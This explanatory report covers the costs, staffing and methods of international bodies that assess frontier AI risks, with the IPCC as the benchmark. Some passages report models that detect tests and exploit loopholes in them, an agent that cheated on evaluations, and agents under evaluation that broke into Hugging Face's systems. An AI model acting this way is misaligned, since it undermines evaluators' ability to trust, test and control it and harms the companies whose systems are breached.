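# Funding and staffing an international body that assesses the risks of frontier AI models

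## What an AI assessment body is and which ones exist

An AI assessment body is a group of experts, supported by staff, that reads the research on artificial intelligence (AI), judges how strong the evidence is and publishes its judgement for governments to use. Two such bodies work internationally. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after a summit in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025. Both are usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which dates from 1988. None of the three makes or enforces rules.

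Governments want such reports because they have to make decisions about AI before the science has settled. The latest edition of the Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A report that comes out late, or gets the newest systems wrong, helps with neither problem. Anyone who sets up or funds an assessment body therefore has to work out what staff, equipment and money it needs to produce reliable reports.

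### Models, evaluations and assessments

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or programming. Developers train it on large amounts of data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and the result can contain trillions of internal numbers, called parameters. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, explained that even the people who build a model still cannot understand most of its inner workings.

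A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observed that models at the frontier a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. A report that takes experts a year to write may therefore describe systems that developers have since replaced.

Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its parameters, so people test for them. An evaluation is a test that measures what a particular AI model can do or how it behaves. The 2024 interim report compared evaluations to spot checks. They reveal strengths and weaknesses, including some dangerous abilities, but guarantee nothing, because a model may behave differently with other users or in other circumstances. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from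 real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability before release.

An assessment is a report that judges what the available evidence, taken together, shows. That evidence includes evaluations, experiments, records of real incidents, economic data and forecasts. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, so they released them with extra safeguards. Each of those tests was an evaluation of one company's model. The Safety Report made an assessment when it considered the tests alongside other research on AI in science and concluded that concern about misuse had risen.

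A consensus report is one whose text a defined group has agreed on under stated rules, with disagreement recorded or settled. The term covers very different arrangements. IPCC scientists write the reports, but government delegates go through the summaries line by line, and Ho and colleagues note that any change the delegates want must fit the underlying scientific report. According to AWP's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, once the delegates accept a summary, its findings count as facts that all governments recognise. The Safety Report is a consensus report only in a loose sense. Its writers have full discretion over the text, its Chair has ultimate responsibility for it, and contributors to the interim edition wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major".

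### The three bodies

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are governments, whose voluntary contributions pay for its work. It does no research of its own. Scientists assess published research in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation. A full assessment comes out every five to seven years and takes the unpaid work of thousands of scientists, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026). The IPCC completed its sixth assessment in March 2023.

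The IPCC's seventh assessment has no agreed publication date. In Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). Many developed countries, small island states and least developed countries wanted all three working-group volumes by 2028, in time for that year's review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya were among those who wanted more time, citing scientific rigour and the burden on reviewers. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four remaining options, under which the last volume would appear between September 2028 and July 2029. At an online meeting in December, governments agreed a budget for 2027, which allows work on the reports to continue, but postponed the timetable decision to their next in-person meeting, in Singapore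 in March 2027 (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). The dispute is relevant to any plan to copy the IPCC for AI because governments that approve the text also control the calendar, and a ten-month delay would matter far more for frontier models than for the climate.

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending governments asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, chairs it. Its secretariat, which organises the work, meetings, review and publication, is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and has further staff at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. An interim edition by 75 experts came out in 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February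 2026, which had more than 30 writers and over 100 contributing experts. The second edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental impact, partly so as to complement the UN Panel. The report contains no policy recommendations.

Governments take part in the Safety Report through an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts but do not approve them. The 2026 report lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the European Union, the OECD and the UN. The United States had a nominee for the interim report but is not on the 2026 list. This is an awkward gap because American companies build many of the frontier models the report covers. However, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the draft.

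The newest body is the UN Panel, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It publishes one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when its members think them necessary. It does not cover military AI, and its reports must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, and the General Assembly appointed the 40 in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected two co-chairs, Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the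 Nobel Peace Prize, and Bengio, who also holds a leading post in the other AI body. UN staff act as the secretariat, within existing resources, but no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN's yearly forum on the subject, in New York in May 2027. The Panel's future after that is uncertain, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it during a review due in 2027, at the Assembly's 82nd session.

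### Where the "IPCC for AI" came from

By 2023 several people had proposed an intergovernmental body that would do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. Ho and colleagues, who included Bengio and came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, developed this idea as a "Commission on Frontier AI". It was one of four institutions they considered. The other three would set safety standards, spread access to advanced AI, and bring researchers together to work on safety.

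The case for the Commission was that experts disagreed widely about what advanced AI would do, including whether it could cause human extinction. Some risks might require international action before any harm occurred, and governments would find it hard to prepare for them without a widely accepted account of where the technology was heading. An internationally representative group of experts could begin to provide that account.

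Ho and his co-authors also doubted that the Commission would work. The IPCC draws on a large and mature science. The physical-science volume of its sixth assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and used 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison. Without a robust discipline to rely on, experts nominated by governments would be more exposed to their governments' interests. Broad representation might also make meaningful agreement harder to reach. And because AI was moving so quickly, "less institutionalized and politically authoritative" advisory panels might serve better than a full Commission.

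The bodies that governments went on to build reflect the doubts about the proposal about as much as the proposal itself. The Safety Report is close to the lighter kind of panel that Ho and colleagues described. One government commissioned it, one person is responsible for the text, and the first results appeared within six months. The UN Panel took longer. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, member states endorsed the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and the resolution followed eleven months later. The Panel resembles the IPCC in its breadth and its reliance on existing research, but its members serve as individuals, and governments don't approve their text line by line. This independence protects the science, but it also makes the Panel's findings easier for a government to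 disown than IPCC summaries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns that such bodies wither when they lose the balance between scientific credibility and political legitimacy.

Calls for stronger international oversight of AI increased in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* reports that more than 20 countries signed an open letter asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to govern AI, while President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio, called for a body that would set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a register of security incidents, according to Report's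 *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November, urged member states to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risk. He also wanted comparable assessments and more capacity in each country to test AI. None of these proposals for governing AI changes the mandate of the Panel or of the Safety Report.

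### Who tests the models

Neither of the two AI bodies tests models. They depend on three kinds of organisation for evidence about a new model. Developers evaluate their own models, usually before release, and publish some of the results. National institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute run tests for their governments. Non-profit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models from several developers.

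Their results reach the assessors mostly through publication and partly through direct contact. A researcher from Apollo belonged to the writing group of the 2026 Safety Report, the UK institute houses the report's secretariat, and developers comment on the draft. These contacts bring in knowledge that has not yet appeared in journals. They also let organisations help shape reports that discuss them, which is one reason the General Assembly requires the UN Panel's members to disclose conflicts of interest.

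An incident in 2026 shows how a test can lead to an assessment. In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Less than four weeks later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the same incident. El Balad's Arabic report on the brief gives the same two figures. The Panel compared the incident with wider research and did not need to repeat METR's work. According to the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it concluded that stopping this breach was no assurance that people could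 reliably control more capable agents. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat that uncertainty as reassuring.

The brief was possible because OpenAI had let outsiders examine what happened, but assessors cannot count on such access. The interim Safety Report of 2024 noted that companies often deny independent auditors the access to models, data and methods needed for a rigorous check, and resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel no power to demand that access.

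Both AI bodies are therefore report-only bodies, which synthesise published research and run no tests. A checking body would also repeat selected tests and audit the evidence that developers publish. A testing body would go further and run its own evaluations on each important new model. Unlike the existing bodies, either would need engineers, computing power and access to models.

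## Decide what the body must do and how often

An assessment body's budget depends mainly on how deeply it examines the evidence and how often it publishes. A body that only reads research can plan its year in advance, but one that tests models cannot, because each new model creates work and developers decide when to release it.

### Three levels of work

The table sets out what report-only, checking and testing bodies produce and need. Each column adds to the one on its left.

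| | Report-only body | Checking body | Testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Annual report, updates, briefs on single topics | Repeats of selected tests, audits of the evidence developers publish | A test report on each important new model |
| Skills | Researchers in each subject, editors, people who can judge the quality of a test | Software engineers, statisticians, specialists who can examine individual test questions | Test designers, experts in hacking and biology, staff who run studies with human participants |
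| Equipment | Research literature, ordinary subscriptions to AI models | Test harnesses, computing power, secure storage for developers' records | Isolated computers, access before release, versions of models without safeguards |

A test harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory and records the result. The studies with human participants provide a human baseline, which is how well people perform on the same task. A model that scores 60% is well below specialists if they score 95%, but above them if they score 40%.

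Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives a novice no useful help with a dangerous experiment. A report-only body can compare the claim with other research and judge how much weight it deserves. A checking body would ask the developer for the questions, the scoring rules and a sample of the answers, rerun part of the test, and publish whether it got the same result. A testing body would write its own questions, put them to the model before release with the safeguards on and off, and compare the results with what novices manage without AI.

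Testing also requires constant maintenance, even in a year without new models, because tests become less useful over time. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) explained that models can memorise the answers to public tests during training, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions private. Models also get almost perfect scores on a growing number of tests, which then no longer distinguish a very capable model from a better one. Tests that make an agent carry out tasks in a working environment stay difficult for longer, but they cost more to build than a quiz, and the Panel found that few organisations had invested enough in them. Evaluators also have to examine a model's internal activity to rule out that it is behaving differently because it has detected the test, and this requires deeper access than ordinary customers get.

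### How fast reports go out of date

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. Epoch AI (2026) counts 17 changes of leader on the index from February 2024 through June 2026, or about seven a year. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. An annual report that describes the leading model when its writers stop collecting evidence therefore covers about one in seven of the year's leaders. The writers can discuss the other six in retrospect, but by then governments have already had to decide what to do about them.

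The delay between the last evidence and publication widens the gap. The estimates below use Epoch's rate and an assumed delay for each type of report.

| Publication | Assumed delay | Changes of leader missed at publication | Missed just before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | 3 months | about 2 | about 9 |
| Six-monthly update | 2 months | about 1 | about 5 |
| Quarterly update | 1 month | 0 or 1 | about 2 |
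| Thematic brief | 1 month | 0 or 1 | no fixed successor |

A change of leader is a crude measure of how quickly conclusions go out of date, because the new leader may be only slightly better than the old one and last year's conclusions may still hold. A weaker model that anyone can download may also matter more for misuse without ever topping the index. The growth of abilities is a better guide. The Panel cited a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows between 3.3 and 8 times in a year, and between 1.8 and 2.8 times in six months. A statement that agents cannot yet do a full day's programming alone could become false well before the next edition.

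Interim updates and thematic briefs are two ways to deal with this problem. An update corrects whatever no longer holds in the last annual report, which takes a full round of reading even if little has changed. A brief covers one development soon after it happens, but leaves the rest of the annual report as it was. The Panel published its first, the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events it describes, which ran from May to July. It saved time by releasing an unedited version, which it can replace with corrected ones. Members also have to divide their time between briefs on frontier models and other subjects, since the Panel plans to cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, and perhaps space and financial markets.

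Some subjects don't need this pace. Stanford University's AI100 project reports once every five years, and its third report came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). At the recent rate, the lead would change about 35 times between editions, but much of what AI100 covers, such as fraud with cloned voices or the public's lack of influence over AI, does not depend on which model is ahead. It therefore makes more sense to vary the schedule by subject than to report on everything more often. The body could publish a broad report each year, an update every six months on frontier capabilities and safeguards only, and briefs when something important happens.

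A testing body has less choice. If one team needs eight weeks to test a model thoroughly, seven new leading models a year would take it 56 weeks. It would fall behind even if it took no holidays, tested no other models and built no new tests. Unless developers let the team start before release, at least half of the leading models would lose their place before it had finished testing them.

### Relying on developers' evidence

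Private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Panel's preliminary report. They also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the eight with reassuring results, even a careful reader who finds no fault with them will be misled about the model's risks.

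A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They argued that the Panel had warned about companies assessing themselves and then based its own claims about capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence", such as benchmark scores and the doubling time for agents' tasks. They asked the Panel to publish its method, including how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and defines consensus. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

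The criticism seems right about the method but slightly overstated about the evidence. The Panel adapted its chart of test scores from Epoch AI's data, and the best-known measurements of task length come from METR. Neither organisation develops frontier models. However, the chart shows the best published score on each test without separating companies' own measurements from those made by outsiders, so readers can't tell how much of the rise depends on the companies' own measurements.

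The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not appear to have replied directly. In its September press release, the Panel said that its UN secretariat supports the scientific work but does not direct it, which addresses the critics' separate concern about political influence but not the question about companies. The brief comes closer to an answer, because METR's investigation meant that the Panel did not have to take OpenAI's or Hugging Face's account on trust. Haste may explain why the earlier report lacked a published method. According to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, António Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they would settle their working methods, set priorities, form working groups and deliver an assessment "in the span of a few months".

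Synthesis works well when people outside the companies hold the evidence. Economists had studied both the United States and Denmark, so the Panel could compare a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. For a new frontier model, the evidence often comes from only one source. A body that only writes reports can reduce the risk of relying on that source at little expense by stating, for each important claim, who ran the test, who decided to publish it and whether anyone has repeated it. If nobody has repeated the test, the body can only lower its confidence in the claim.

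### Why checking takes skilled people

Repeating a test sounds like routine work, but several prominent results from 2026 depended on choices that a non-specialist would probably miss.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), published by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gives two valid scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness, which favours no company, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with. The Foundation treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The higher score may be more useful for assessing risk, because it shows what the model can do with its developer's tools. An assessor who knew only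 one score could conclude that the model had a long way to go, or that it had mastered the test. To explain the gap, someone has to understand both harnesses, run them and study the records.

METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they score attempts where the model cheated. Counting these attempts as failures shortens the horizon, counting them as successes lengthens it, and excluding them leaves fewer attempts to base the estimate on. METR did not consider the figures robust. A body checking them would need staff to read what the model did, decide which attempts broke the rules and choose the scoring that fits the question governments are asking, because running the software again could not settle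 the matter.

In other cases the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower a model's score and prior exposure raises it, so nobody could tell from the score alone how good a model was.

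An audit like this would take one engineer 552 hours, or about 14 working weeks, assuming four hours for each of the 138 problems. An independent second reading would double that. Ten checks of this size a year, with one reader each, would occupy about three engineers, so a checking body would have to be selective. The best candidates are results that come from a single developer and would change one of the report's main conclusions if they were wrong.

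The SWE-bench audit also weakens the case against using developers' evidence. A developer found and published the faults in the test, although its own models had been scored on it. An assessment body that excluded everything companies produce would have missed this useful correction.

### Dividing the work

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argued that no single institution could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. It proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. Independent scientists in another organisation would write a narrower one on advanced AI at least once a year. This would require two secretariats and two rounds of review, often with the same experts. The paper suggested observer seats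 and shared staff to coordinate the work, but warned that if the links were too close, UN delays could hold up the faster report.

Governments now have two reports but not this division of labour. The UN Panel is broad, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but governments do not approve its text. In that respect it resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, a model they thought would suit AI less well. They feared that a scientist-led UN report might dilute the treatment of AI risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from governments' participation. The current arrangement therefore duplicates work without the main political benefit that was supposed to justify it. However, the Panel has already published quickly, which it probably could not have done if it had written its report with governments. Pouget and colleagues also thought that a UN-led scientific report would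 be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to combine speed and legitimacy in one body. They proposed an expert committee of 15 to 20 people and four working groups of similar size, for a total of roughly 75 to 100 seats. Each group would publish a report and a six-month update every year, and the committee would write an annual report combining them. That makes nine scheduled documents a year, not counting special reports. Working groups could release drafts as soon as they had approved them, so governments would not have to wait for the annual report.

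In this plan, a council of 40 governments would approve the annual report. A two-thirds majority could change the text, and any government could add a footnote of dissent, but no single government could block publication. The council's approval would give the report legitimacy but make it somewhat less independent, because 27 governments could overrule the scientists on a scientific finding. The plan also requires a large staff to process its many documents, none of which would involve new tests.

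Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, proposed a consortium of developers and independent evaluators to coordinate testing. They listed only six outside organisations that evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks at the time. In their view, these evaluators lacked diversity and independence, and the field as a whole spent its effort poorly. A consortium could reduce the number of separate arrangements. For example, five developers, six evaluators and ten national institutes would need 140 direct links between the groups, but only 21 links to a consortium. It would also save evaluators from building the same test several times. But developers would belong to the organisation that coordinates the tests of their models, which would give governments outside it reason to question the results.

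A new institution would also take time to build. The IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and another two years to produce its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. In September 2026, more than 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution that would also "enable verification", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Verification would probably require a testing body, or at least formal access to other organisations' tests.

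Leaving the tests to national institutes avoids most of this delay. Some already have specialists and working relationships with developers, and Pouget and colleagues suggested that institutes could collect confidential data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. The disadvantage is weaker legitimacy. When Pouget and colleagues compared possible hosts for the narrow report, they rated the institutes' network strong at resisting political disputes but weak on global inclusion, because its members were few and mostly wealthy. Institutes may also duplicate each other's tests or produce results that aren't comparable. A UN-supported network for building AI capacity, which has 27 centres in five regions according to WAM, could eventually widen participation, but training people to use and test AI locally is very different from testing a frontier model before release.

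For an international body with limited money, the most practical choice is probably to write the reports, check a small number of decisive results and leave the full tests to national institutes. This avoids competing with the institutes for the same specialists. But it depends on the institutes sharing their methods and records, and their governments may prefer to keep some results secret. The international body would then have to trust a government's account of those results instead of a company's.

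## What a climate assessment costs and who pays

The IPCC is the best guide to the cost of writing reports, because its published budget is detailed enough to show the cost of a single journey. A trust fund pays for its meetings, travel and secretariat, and governments and a few international organisations contribute to the fund voluntarily. They gave 207.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) between 1989 and June 2025, or about CHF 5.7 million a year (IPCC, 2025). The fund does not pay the authors salaries, and governments and research institutes cover many other costs outside it. An AI body's budget copied from the IPCC's would therefore omit most of the resources that a climate assessment uses.

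### What the trust fund buys

In August 2025, the IPCC's secretariat proposed a 2026 budget of CHF 12.19 million. It had reduced this to CHF 12,064,117 by the time governments met in Lima in October.

| Category | CHF | Share | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and expert meetings | 4,843,800 | 40% | Travel to 21 meetings |
| Secretariat | 3,181,139 | 26% | Salaries, administrative charges |
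| Other expenditure | 2,024,378 | 17% | Technical editing in five languages, communications, data centres |
| Governing bodies | 2,014,800 | 17% | Two sessions of the member governments, meetings of the elected leadership |

Governments approved the 2026 budget in Lima but postponed a decision on one charge, according to the IPCC's draft report of the session (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which houses the secretariat in Geneva, had been providing some administrative services free and now wanted CHF 300,000 a year for them. Without that charge, the 2026 budget would be about CHF 11.8 million. Governments apparently did not change the budget at the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, based on the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026).

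Travel is the largest cost. The 2026 budget allows for 1,367 journeys at CHF 4,000 each, or about CHF 5.5 million, which is 45% of the total. This money helps people from developing countries and economies in transition to attend. Other participants need funding from elsewhere, usually from their governments or employers.

When governments approve an IPCC report line by line, the session normally lasts five days and costs CHF 830,000 at standard rates. The IPCC (2025) budgets CHF 70,000 a day to run the session, or CHF 350,000 in total, and CHF 480,000 for 120 journeys. Three of these sessions, one for each volume of the seventh assessment, take up a quarter of the provisional budget for 2028. An AI body that wanted governments to approve an annual report in the same way would have to pay for such a session every year.

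A meeting of experts costs much less than an approval session. With 40 funded participants, it costs CHF 187,200, including the 17% that the IPCC adds to travel costs as a reserve for other expenses. If the UN Panel on AI flew all 40 of its members to four meetings a year at these rates, it would spend about CHF 750,000, less than the cost of one approval session.

Actual costs are usually lower than the standard rates suggest. A five-day session in Hangzhou in February 2025 had a budget of CHF 830,000, but the IPCC had recorded only CHF 625,209 of spending on it by the end of June. In Lima, the fund paid for 78 travellers, including staff and translators, although the budget allowed for 120 journeys. In 2025, the IPCC spent CHF 6.9 million out of a revised budget of CHF 10.4 million. For 2026, the secretariat expected to spend CHF 8.8 million if it carried out its normal programme, according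 to a fundraising paper (IPCC, 2026). CHF 7 million to 9 million a year is therefore a better starting point for planning than 12 million. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the operating budget at about $9 million, which is much closer to what the IPCC spends than to what governments approve. Donors gave even less than this in 2025, only CHF 3.8 million, and the IPCC drew on its savings.

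### What it could save

The fundraising paper includes a plan for severe cuts. From 2027, the IPCC would hold every meeting online, stop supporting its co-chairs and suspend travel to outreach events. It would also publish the seventh assessment without technical editing, translation or printing. Annual spending would fall to about CHF 3 million, compared with CHF 9.8 million for the normal programme in 2027. Nearly all of the remaining spending would go to the secretariat.

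This is probably close to the minimum cost of a large international assessment with unpaid authors. An AI body could accept some of these savings more easily than the IPCC, because its experts are used to working online and a report with a short life does not need printing. But when the IPCC's secretariat compared the costs of meeting in person and online, governments in Lima strongly emphasised that people from developing countries need to be in the room to take part on equal terms. Time zones and poor connections affect some members far more than others. If an AI body met online to save money on flights, governments outside the main AI powers might trust its findings less.

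Fuller representation of countries would also require a larger budget. IPCC's *Cost Implications for Add. DC EIT Travel* (2025) calculated that paying for two delegates from each eligible country at every session would add CHF 4.32 million over four years. That would fund 1,080 more journeys but no additional scientists on the author teams. Governments postponed the decision on whether to pay for the extra travel.

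Translation is a smaller cost, but it is slow. The 2026 budget includes CHF 662,690 for technical editing in five languages. In Lima, governments noted that this work was late for the sixth assessment, which had come out more than two years earlier. They told the secretariat to concentrate on the summaries and glossaries, and to finish editing and translating future reports within a year of their completion. A year's delay is tolerable for a climate report because governments will use it for most of a decade, but at the recent pace, about seven new models would take the lead before the last translation of an AI report appeared. An AI body should therefore pay for translators to work alongside the writers, at least on the summary, and accept that some translations will be discarded when the text changes.

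Managing conflicts of interest is a minor cost for the IPCC, which budgets CHF 15,000 a year for advice on them, but it would probably be a larger one for an AI body. Most climate authors work for universities and public institutes, whereas many experts on frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope for a grant from one. Someone has to check these connections before each appointment and again when people change jobs.

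### A secretariat of 17

The secretariat had 17 staff in March 2026, including a junior officer on a temporary placement, according to an IPCC progress report (2026). The trust fund does not pay all of them. The WMO pays the Secretary, the UN Environment Programme pays the Deputy Secretary, and China paid for a junior officer in 2025. If the fund pays the other 14 and the budget also covers one vacant post, each of these 15 posts costs about CHF 170,000 a year. This is a useful guide to the cost of employing ordinary staff in Geneva, but not people who can test frontier models.

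The staff arrange travel and visas, run the websites for nominating authors and reviewing drafts, negotiate with host countries, keep the accounts and answer the press, but they do not write the assessment. For the first joint meeting of the three working groups, in Paris in December 2025, they arranged travel for 251 of the 700 people who attended. They were also preparing for 15 meetings with more than 1,000 funded participants in total. Between October 2025 and the middle of March 2026, they worked on 39 legal agreements, including some that give authors access to scientific journals.

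Much of this effort comes from the rules of the host organisation. The WMO's new administrative software requires a profile for each funded traveller, which takes about two weeks to create or update. The WMO also wants travel requests 21 days in advance, so the whole process takes about five weeks. An AI body that wanted to bring experts together for a brief on a sudden incident could miss its deadline before they were able to travel. It would have to work online, register its experts in advance or negotiate faster procedures with its host. A new organisation could write its own rules, but it would have to pay for the accountants, lawyers and personnel officers that the WMO partly supplies.

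### What governments pay outside the fund

Each of the IPCC's working groups has a technical support unit, a paid team that organises the group's work. Its staff help authors keep to the schedule, manage successive drafts, collect reviewers' comments, and prepare figures and data for publication. The task force that develops methods for counting national greenhouse gas emissions also has a unit. For the first half of 2025, the IPCC listed the units' hosts as China and France for Working Group I; the Netherlands and Singapore for Working Group II; Germany, Malaysia and the United States for Working Group III; and Japan and Pakistan for the task force.

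Most of this support never appears in the trust fund's budget, so its cost is hard to find. The Malaysian part of Working Group III's unit is a partial exception. The revised 2025 budget included CHF 620,575 for it in the August version and CHF 904,508 in the October version. Neither amount is the unit's full annual cost, because the money came from earmarked gifts over several years, such as CHF 96,219 from Australia in 2025, and the unit also has staff in Germany and Luxembourg.

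Japan's payments to the task force's unit, which pass through the IPCC's accounts, are a better guide. They ranged from about CHF 0.98 million to CHF 1.38 million a year between 2014 and 2024. If each of the four units costs CHF 1.0 million to 1.4 million a year, the total is CHF 4.0 million to 5.6 million. The working groups' units may well cost more, because they support more authors and most of the units are spread over several countries.

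In-kind support makes an international body look cheaper than it is, and it can also stop. The WMO's request for CHF 300,000 was for a service that had been free. In 2025, institutions in Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States hosted the data centres that preserve the information behind the IPCC's reports, but the trust fund also had to budget CHF 270,236 for the centres' work that year, and the secretariat described this support as exceptional. An AI body that uses a national institute's offices, staff or computers should record what they would cost to replace, even if it gets them free.

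The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012 on similar lines to the IPCC, pays for part of its technical support from its own trust fund. More of the cost therefore appears in its budget, and a country that could not finance a whole support unit can host one more easily. But a shortfall in the fund directly threatens the jobs of the staff who coordinate the authors. IPBES governments approved two assessments in December 2024, and four more were under way in October 2025. A joint workshop with the IPCC, planned for the second half of 2026, still depended on IPBES finding the money.

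### The authors' unpaid time

The IPCC appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries for the three volumes of its seventh assessment. They or their employers bear the cost of their time. Published figures for that time are rough. Inside Climate News writes that the researchers "volunteer hundreds of hours", which is a journalist's description but is enough to estimate a range.

The lower end of "hundreds" of hours per author cannot be much below 300. The budgets provide for four meetings of each working group's authors, and the one in Paris lasted five days. If the others are as long, an author spends 160 hours in meetings alone. That leaves 140 hours over three years for reading, writing and answering comments, which is very little. The upper end is about 900 hours. For all 664 authors, the total is between 199,200 and 597,600 hours, the work of 117 to 352 people employed full time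 for a year of 1,700 working hours.

If an author costs as much as the average member of the secretariat, an hour of an author's time costs CHF 100. The authors' time is then worth CHF 20 million to 60 million, or roughly CHF 7 million to 20 million a year over three years of drafting. Many authors earn less than staff in Geneva, so the total would be lower at local wages. But the calculation leaves out authors who work on the other reports in the same cycle, and contributors who write only short passages.

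It also leaves out the reviewers' time. More than 4,500 experts registered to review the first draft of the IPCC's special report on cities, and they submitted more than 30,000 comments. If each comment took ten minutes to write and five to answer, this round of review on one report would have taken 7,500 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work.

Together, these figures give a rough cost for one year of drafting. The figure for the trust fund's spending comes from the IPCC, and the other rows are estimates based on the assumptions in the last column.

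| Item | CHF million a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trust fund | 6.9 to 8.8 | Spending in 2025 and the forecast for 2026 |
| Technical support units | 4.0 to 5.6 | Four units at about the price of the one Japan pays for |
| Secretary and Deputy Secretary | 0.5 | CHF 250,000 each |
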